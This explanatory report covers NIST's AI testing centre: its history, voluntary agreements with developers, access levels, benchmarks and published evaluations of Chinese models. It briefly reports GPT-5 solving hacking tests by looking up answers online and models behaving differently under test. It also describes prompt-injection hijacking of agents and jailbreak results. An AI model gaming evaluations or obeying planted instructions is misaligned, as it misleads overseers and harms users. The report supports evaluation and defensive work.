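# NIST and the testing of frontier AI models: the voluntary system, the proposed mandates and the capacity they would need

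## What NIST is and how it came to test AI models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It houses a small unit, set up in November 2023, that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, take part by agreement. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to have their models tested before release. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this, and a new Congress meets in January 2027.

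The unit (called "the Center" in this report) has had three names. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two administrations have wanted rather different things from it, but its legal position has hardly changed. Neither the Center nor NIST has any power over the companies whose models the Center tests.

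### A measurement agency without regulatory power

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, to give the country standard weights and measures and a national physical laboratory. It took its present name in 1988. About 3,400 people work there. They run the atomic clock behind the country's official time and certify more than 1,300 reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories can use to check the accuracy of their instruments. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, also lists calibration, laboratory accreditation and a national database of software vulnerabilities among the agency's services.

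NIST also writes guidance. Its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework tells organizations how to manage the risk of attacks on their computers, and its AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organizations that build or use AI. Both are voluntary for private companies.

NIST is not a regulator. It cannot license a product, inspect a company without its consent, fine anyone, or forbid a sale. Its work is binding only when someone else makes it so. The Cybersecurity Framework became compulsory for federal agencies because a president ordered them to use it. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed a law directing NIST to investigate why. NIST published its final report on the two towers in 2005 with 30 recommendations, which had force only where the people who write and adopt building codes took them up.

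Setting a standard, running a test and enforcing the result are separate jobs, though talk of "NIST regulating AI" tends to treat them as one. With gasoline pumps, for example, NIST publishes the handbook that gives the tolerances for commercial measuring devices, including how far a pump may stray from a true gallon. State and local inspectors test the pumps. If a pump fails, state law lets officials take it out of service, and NIST has no part in that.

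For an AI model, the standard would specify what to measure and how, including which hacking tasks to set, which tools to allow, how many attempts to give and what score should cause concern. Running the test requires access to the model, computers and people who know how to get the model's best performance. Enforcement means deciding that a result is unacceptable and that the developer must therefore delay, restrict or repair the model, which requires legal power. An agency can be good at setting standards and running tests but have no role in enforcement.

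In 2026, for example, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Center, the office with the testing expertise, as only peripherally involved in both cases. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models.

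### Frontier models, safeguards and mandates

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US law has no single definition of the term, and definitions vary from bill to bill. Drafters have two main ways to define it, and an executive order of October 2023 used both.

One way is by capability. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered any "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across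 many targets, and evading human control through deception. The definition closely matches the concern, but it is hard to use as a trigger for testing because nobody can be sure a model meets it until someone has tested it.

The other way is by the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department settled on something better, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold. A developer can work out before training begins whether such a rule will cover its model, but the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous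 the model is.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public or to customers. Safeguards are measures the developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. The 2023 order counted a model as dual-use even if it reached users with safeguards in place. That rule is sensible for a tester because a safeguard can fail or an attacker can get around it, and the model still has the underlying ability. For the same reason, testers sometimes ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

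A testing mandate is a legal duty on developers to have certain models tested by the government or by an outside party that the government approves. A mandate might include detailed rules for what happens after a bad result, or none.

### The order of October 2023 and the first institute

The idea of building AI oversight on NIST is older than the Center. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a paper asking for more federal funding for NIST. The idea's appeal is fairly clear, since the agency already existed, companies were used to working with it, and people who disagree about regulation can still agree on wanting better measurement.

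President Biden gave NIST a much larger role with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to executive branch agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe and secure AI. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, start work on benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", and set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm.

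All of that was guidance, but Section 4.2 of the order placed a duty on companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce was to require developers of potential dual-use models to report to the government on their training activities and how they protected them; who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run the model) and how the weights were kept secure; and how their models had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST had written that guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

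This was the closest the federal government had come to compulsory testing, but it still fell well short of it. The interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to send. NIST was responsible for the standard and the developer for the test, but nobody was responsible for enforcement. The section would have given the government information, but it did not let anyone hold back a model whose results were alarming.

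The Center was created as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the order. The United Kingdom created its own institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the same time. The American institute was set up through an administrative change inside the department, without the involvement of Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* pointed this out and warned that the department could alter or abolish the institute just as easily.

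Alongside the institute, NIST set up a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organizations to advise on how to measure AI safety. It later grew to about 280 members. It is hard to tell how much the consortium did because, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements.

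The agreements with developers mattered more. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the institute access to the companies' models. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a secondary source, the agreements date from August 29, 2024, and the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November. The agreements were voluntary. They did not depend on the reporting duty, and that independence became important a few months later.

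### Revocation, and a new remit in 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This removed the presidential basis for the reporting duty. Another order, published on January 31 (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110 and to draw up an action plan for AI.

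The institute survived the review but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the change on Tuesday, June 3, 2025. The date is inferred from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published the next day. NIST (2025) confirmed in its June announcements that the Center would stay within the agency.

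"Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It is unclear which limits he meant, since the institute had never had the power to impose any and the one binding duty in the 2023 order had lost its basis in January. Still, the remark signaled the direction of policy clearly enough. The Center was now to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, study the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and resist foreign regulation of American technology.

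The testing changed less than the rhetoric. The 2023 order had singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the 2025 remit named both again as "demonstrable risks", along with chemical weapons. The remit's examples omit models that evade human control, the third danger in the 2023 definition, but the list begins with "such as", so the Center can still test for it.

In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which identified nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Much of the plan's work on preparing for more capable AI falls to the Center. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists that work as bringing expertise on frontier AI into government, developing evaluations and standards, continuously monitoring the field, and sharing the findings. The plan also recommended that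 the NIST consortium work with industry on a measurement science that would promote the development of AI. NIST cited that recommendation in May 2026 when it removed "safety" from the consortium's name and reorganized it into six task groups, including one on testing and evaluation and another on chemical and biological security. The plan makes policy recommendations to agencies and places no obligations on developers.

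### "Super intelligence" and the Center's present tasks

The latest name change, which is unrelated to testing, came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever it would have written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order does little else. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in the US Code and leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

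Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted that the usage can cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes humans at every cognitive task. In federal documents, the phrase now also covers systems as simple as a spam filter. The Center's new title therefore does not mean that it has moved on to more powerful systems.

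On its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the Center has six tasks:

- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk;
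- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave;
- to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and on tests;
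- to represent American interests abroad, against what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation and in the bodies that set international standards.

Apart from replacing "AI" with "SI", this list is almost identical to the one Lutnick's department issued in June 2025. The first task is setting standards, the next three are mostly testing, and none is enforcement. The word "unclassified" in the second task limits NIST's role, because the president's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives classified cyber testing to other departments and leaves NIST a consulting role.

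The Center's work in 2026 fits the list. It evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the Center needed no agreement with the developers. NIST also reports a memorandum under which the Center helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that federal offices might buy.

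A Secretary of Commerce wrote all six tasks, and another could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Some legislators want to write the Center and its duties into statute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced that he would do so in a bill called the Great American AI Act, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026, partly for the same purpose. According to MeriTalk, a version of that bill cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further. A House bill, H.R. 8516, would direct NIST's director to establish the Center, "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

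Congress could codify the Center without requiring companies to submit their models for testing. The Center would then be harder to abolish, but it would still test American companies' unreleased models only when the companies chose to provide them.

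## How the government tests a model today

The Center tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. The developer supplies a version of the model. The Center's staff choose which dangers to examine, give the model tasks and compare its results with those of other models, sometimes with help from other agencies. They then report their findings to the developer and occasionally to the public. Because taking part is voluntary, a company can hold something back at almost every stage. The Center does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model.

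### The agreements

The Center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By the date of the announcement, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That number is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company or depth of testing. A quick check of a minor update would presumably count the same as a long examination of a new flagship model.

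Research on how to test models can matter as much as the tests. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and NIST will jointly develop datasets, workflows and shared methods for adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse it. Microsoft signed a separate agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

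A company can decline to sign, or it can work with a government for years and then hold back a particular model. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, though British testers had examined earlier Claude models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that UK AISI can still find problems later, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

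### Handing over the model

Developers "frequently" give the Center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. These versions let testers measure ability, because a model with full safeguards may refuse tasks it can perform. Testing the safeguards requires the version that customers will use, so a thorough evaluation needs both.

Testers can have much deeper access than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can prompt the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives full access to the internal workings. The paper treats information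 about the model and the time allowed for testing separately. The table shows what a tester gains from each kind of access.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak points, though a refusal may hide an ability |
| Reduced safeguards | Query a version without refusal training, or with its filters off | Roughly how much the model can do at its most helpful, and how much protection the safeguards add |
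| Reasoning traces | Read the text the model produces while working toward an answer | Whether a poor result reflects a refusal, a lack of effort or a real limit |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Abilities that prompting does not bring out, and what someone able to modify the model could get from it |
| Weights, or equivalent internal access | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Abilities and hidden behavior that a tester can miss entirely by looking only at answers |
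| Internal documents | Read about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests | Where to look for problems, and whether the company's safety claims hold up |

A developer has legitimate reasons to refuse testers the deeper levels of access. A tester who can see the model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct parts of a valuable design, and a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses would help attackers. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could manage most of these problems with controls that auditors in other industries already use, or by letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to NIST's list of releases, the Center has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for this kind of remote access. Charnock and colleagues also argued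 that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. Those assessments support the argument less than they seem to, since most of the access companies have volunteered is shallow.

The paper combines the three aspects into suggested levels for different occasions. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access would suit cases where the decision to release the model depends on the result.

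Lack of time can limit testing as much as lack of access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organization, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues wrote that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The developer largely decides how long testers get, because it sets the release date.

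The companies' own accounts give some idea of what the Center has received. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the US and British governments versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also describes sharing documents on the design and known weaknesses of the safeguards, and live scores from the company's classifiers, filters that judge whether a conversation is harmful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similarly deep access for the British testers. For the Center, it mentions early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user.

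If a developer withheld the unprotected version, the documents or the model itself, the Center could still test the public product after release. It would then face the same filters and usage limits as any other customer.

### Choosing the risks and setting the tasks

Cybersecurity is easier to test on a computer than biology or chemical weapons, the other two dangers named in the Center's remit. Testers can give a model vulnerable software and check automatically whether the model's attack works. Biology is harder because testers need to know whether an answer would help somebody in a laboratory. When the Center tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, it measured how often the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

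Most of the tasks come in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Some consist of questions with short answers. In others, the model acts as an agent, working through a long task with software tools and seeing the result of each step before it takes the next. The Center runs its agents on Inspect, testing software from UK AISI, and gives each one a budget measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In 2026 it allowed one million weighted tokens per attempt on its main hacking benchmark. Tokens the model wrote counted in full, new tokens it read counted at 25%, and tokens it reread counted at 2%.

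The way a test is run affects the score. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt format supplied by the model's developer. Getting a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, is a large part of their work. They also have to check how a model reached its answers, since CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some hacking exercises by looking up solutions online.

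To put a new model's scores in context, the Center's published evaluations mainly compare them with other models' scores. This shows how far the new model exceeds the models people can already obtain. A comparison with human performance would help show whose work the model could do. Human performance does influence some of the benchmarks the Center uses. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes only those that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

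The choice of tasks can change how capable a model appears, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. The Center had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them used problems that were not publicly available. On one of these, which tested converting software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were closer on a well-known public set of programming problems, at 74% and 81%.

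A developer under agreement can still influence what the Center examines. If the developer declines to switch off a biology filter, for instance, the Center cannot measure how the model would respond without it.

### Other agencies and classified tests

The Center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), made up of specialists from across the government. They regularly give the Center feedback and may take part in evaluations. This helps because people who are good at testing language models do not necessarily know which step in making a weapon is the hard one, and people who do know may be unable to discuss it outside a classified setting.

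The Center leads unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use secret information to design tasks or judge the answers. NIST said the agreements make this testing possible, which does not mean that every developer must provide every model for it. Outsiders will find it very hard to check the conclusions of a test whose questions are secret.

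### What developers fixed

After a test, the Center reports its findings to the developer. NIST describes the changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements". On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published examples.

The Center found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer session the agent was working in and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. The Center had seen the product before launch, but OpenAI's account suggests that the Center found these flaws while testing the released version, so a single test before release would probably have missed them.

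Testers from the Center and UK AISI examined several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only the specific attack the testers had used. Anthropic did not say which government's testers had found which problem.

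Both accounts come from companies describing work that reflects well on them, and neither company listed findings it chose not to address. UK AISI, one of the two testers, gave the accounts some support by welcoming them and referring its readers to them. They are good evidence that government testers can find faults that a well-funded developer has missed, but poor evidence of how often developers act on those findings, since a company would be unlikely to publicize a warning it had ignored.

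### Which results reach the public

The American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by one of OpenAI's o1. UK AISI lists the o1 evaluation under December 18, 2024.

The evaluations that NIST published from September 2025 to July 2026 were of Chinese models: two generations of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 test was again a joint one, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Evaluators gave the model initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network. TechInformed reported that the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

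Most of the Center's 40-odd evaluations have stayed private. NIST's May 2026 announcement did not commit the Center or the companies to publishing anything, and in late November the newest evaluation featured on the Center's page was still the one of GLM-5.2 from July. Congress and the public cannot judge the testing of American models without seeing the reports, though some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. The evaluations of Chinese models provide the best available view of the Center's methods. They offer little evidence of how it deals with a reluctant company, because DeepSeek and Z.ai could not refuse it anything.

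### DeepSeek, September 2025

The Center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

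CAISI later printed scores for most of these models in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. They are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
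| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1, which the Center considered DeepSeek's best model, on all eight benchmarks. The margin was more than 28 percentage points on both cyber benchmarks but less than one point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 did better against the other American models. It beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and gpt-oss on everything except the two cyber benchmarks.

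The security results were starker. The Center tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details. The Center also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals. When the jailbreak was used, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

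Two of the findings are more limited than the headline suggests. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini, so the comparison does not show that American models are generally cheaper. When the Center repeated the comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was hardly weak on adoption, as downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

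The Center also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many such responses from DeepSeek's models as from the others. This test has more to do with the Center's 2025 remit to look for foreign influence than with dangerous abilities.

### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a full account of how the Center tested the model. The Center downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai appeared to serve to its users. To check its setup, the Center first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

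The Center accessed the American models through their developers' online services. For the ability tests, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model) switched off. Refusal training, which is part of the model itself, stayed active in every model the Center tested. The public could not have run the same comparison, because the versions available to them have the filters on.

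| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not reported |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
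| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

These models all score 95% or more on the mathematics tests, but the cyber and software tests still separate them. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working attack, using 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on 285 difficult hacking puzzles. PortBench is the Center's private test of converting software between programming languages. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the Center found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

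To turn many scores into one estimate of ability, the Center borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is one half. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, CAISI gave that model 800 points and gave 1,260 to GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

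By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The Center concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the Center's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had to develop attacks but was given no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The American models had their normal public protections switched on for these tests.

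Agents running on GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek's had in 2025. The Center tried 31 publicly known attacks, planting instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar entries or documents, and none succeeded. It then used software to search for attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, and the Center called the model only "potentially" more robust.

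CAISI had the weights, the deepest access in the table above, but it tested these safeguards only through prompts and did not try a version with the refusal training removed. It acknowledged that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals. CAISI completed the assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026), a month after the weights became available to download.

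## What a test result can and cannot show

While testing is voluntary, a developer that disagrees with one of the Center's scores can disregard it. Under a testing mandate, the same score might delay a product or restrict who can buy it, so officials would need results firm enough to act on and to defend if the developer objected. Current tests can produce such results when they find a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks one.

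### From a score to a judgment of risk

A score is only a count of tasks completed. A tester has to make four inferences to judge risk from it.

| Inference | What has to be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the task | The model did the task in the way the tester intended | The answer was in its training data, the task is faulty, or the model cheated |
| From the task to the capability | Results on these tasks carry over to similar ones | There are too few tasks or attempts, elicitation is weak, or the model behaves differently under test |
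| From the capability to the threat | Someone could use the ability against a real target | Real targets have defenders, and attackers need other skills and materials |
| From the threat to the harm | Attacks would happen and do serious damage | Safeguards, defenders and the attackers' own choices affect the outcome |

UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, involved several of these steps. One test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

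UK AISI inferred from this result that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. The institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

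A failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, an exercise about attacking industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

Testers can measure the real threat more accurately by using realistic targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that attackers could use OpenAI's newest flagship model to put real systems at meaningful risk. Irregular did not see the model succeed against fully hardened targets, those with strong protections. OpenAI nonetheless rated it Critical, a level of hacking ability that its rules define in terms of hardened systems, and gave its reasons in the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two judgments may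 be compatible, since OpenAI also ran its own tests on browsers and operating systems, but a law that used the word "hardened" would have to define it.

The step from threat to harm is the least certain. Skeptics of the alarm over Mythos argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This is a fair objection to predicting harm directly from a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless. GPT-5.5's safeguards, the work of defenders, or attackers' slowness to adopt the model could each explain the lack of a catastrophe.

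### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

A model may finish a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run it several times. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of the underlying success rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which OpenAI uses for some of its error bars. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the ends of the interval are

( *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

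For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For Mythos Preview, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10, so the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from further into its development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The table gives the intervals for these results and for some hypothetical ones.

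| Completions | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (first Mythos Preview version, GPT-5.5) | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 (newer Mythos Preview version) | 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 (hypothetical) | 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| 30 (hypothetical) | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

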